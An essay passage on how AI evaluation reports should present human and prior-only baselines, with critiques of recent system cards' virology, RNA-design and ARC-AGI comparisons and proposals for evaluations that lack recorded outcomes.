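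A checklist has little effect if researchers leave parts of it blank. In the copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* filled out for one preprint, the entry for the intended sample size is empty. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three AI developers' spring 2025 reports against STREAM. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all of them.

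### What AI laboratories publish

In practice, the closest thing to this form is the system card, which developers publish with a new model. Anthropic's September card includes several of the recommended comparisons, but on different tests.

Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test with images, while experts averaged 0.221. The card's section on the test gives no score without the images and no prior-only baseline. These may not matter for Anthropic's purpose of judging whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, since knowledge recalled from textbooks could be as dangerous as knowledge read from a picture. But to show that Claude reads laboratory images better than virologists do, one would also need its score without the images.

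The card's best comparison with humans is a task in which participants predict how well RNA sequences will perform an unknown function, then design better ones. The 57 human participants were supposed to spend no more than two to three hours on it, the models had a two-hour limit on tool use, and the same rubric applied to both. In another version, the models also received eight earlier attempts with their scores, and Anthropic says those results are not comparable with the human ones.

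Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 matches "the top US labor-market performers" on this task. The model's prediction scores exceeded the 90th percentile of the human participants, and its design scores exceeded the 75th. Of its eight prediction runs, only the best is reported as beating the top participant. The conclusion is therefore reasonable for prediction if "top" means about the best tenth, but less well supported for design.

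In a third test, models estimated whether 1,000 altered virus shells would assemble correctly. The card compares the models with a simple application of ESM-2, an existing model of protein sequences, and reports results under five conditions with different data and tools. The test has no human baseline. ESM-2 also uses the sequences, so it is closer to Goldberg's formula than to a prior-only baseline. Beating it is more informative than beating a guess, because it shows that a model predicts better than a standard tool.

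Laboratories already run many tests twice under different conditions. For example, Fable 5.1 scored 86.2% on a chart-reading test with tools and 42.6% without them. A third run without the charts would show how many answers the model can guess, and would probably take little extra work.

The opening safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly compare the model with earlier OpenAI models. That suits tests of whether a model handles harmful requests safely, where nobody is claiming to outperform experts. OpenAI also warns that it built some of these tests from difficult cases, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A report that claims superhuman judgment should include a similar warning when its test cases are unusual.

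OpenAI's announcement of the same model does compare it with humans, reporting that Astra beat a human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, "effectively reaching human parity". Readers need to know whether that baseline represents a typical player or one of the best to interpret this result. The same question arose over the human score on ARC-AGI-2.

### When an evaluator cannot fill in the whole form

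The most obvious objection to these tests is the time they take, most of which goes to human judging. Anyone with the outcomes can calculate the simplest prior-only baselines in minutes, and testing the system without the evidence takes one more run. But at ten minutes a case, an expert would need more than 100 hours to judge 625 cases. An evaluator who can get expert judgments on only 200 could still run the system and the baselines on all 625, and report the human comparison with its wider interval. Two hundred cases are enough to detect a difference of about 9 percentage points between the system and the expert, if only one of them is right on 20% of the cases.

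Evaluators can also publish one row for each case, with its subgroup, its outcome, the expert's answer, and the system's answers with and without the evidence. Readers could then calculate most of the figures on the form themselves. Where privacy rules prevent publishing individual cases, counts for each subgroup would still allow many of the calculations.

For a claim about decisions in one population, a hospital manager can rightly say that patients care about outcomes, not about how the system reaches its answers. The top row of the standard therefore doesn't require the evidence to be withheld. The manager should still want to know whether a free rule would do as well as an expensive system. If the company reports only the top row, the hospital also needs to track its own base rate, in case it drifts from the one in the test.

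Many judgments have no recorded outcome. Nobody can look up the correct grade for an essay or learn whether a prisoner who stayed in prison would have reoffended. Evaluators often use experts' opinions as the answer key instead, so every disagreement with the experts counts as a mistake, as in the test on AI safety proposals. In such cases, the evaluator can report how often the system agrees with an expert, how often two experts agree with each other, and how often a prior-only rule matches the experts. A system that agrees with individual experts more often than they agree with each other may summarize expert opinion well, which is useful but is not superhuman accuracy.

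Some of the other checks don't require known outcomes, though they cannot show whether an answer is right. An evaluator can replace a strong essay with a weak one on the same topic, or change a decisive fact in a prisoner's file, and measure how much the system's answer changes. For forecasts, the evaluator can publish the answers now and score them once the outcomes are known.

The hardest objection to answer is that evidence and prior knowledge cannot always be separated. A doctor's note may describe a rash and include the doctor's guess about its cause. That guess combines what the doctor saw with what the doctor already knew about similar patients, so some people will disagree with any rule for dividing the note.

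The evaluator can reveal each case in stages and report the system's score after each one. The system might first receive only the patient's age and sex, then the test results, then the doctor's description of the rash, and finally the doctor's guess. If most of its advantage over the doctors it is compared with appears at the last stage, much of its success probably comes from the doctor who wrote the note. The order affects how much each stage seems to add, since a guess that comes last may repeat what the system has already learned. Running the stages again with the guess first would show how much the guess overlaps with the other information.
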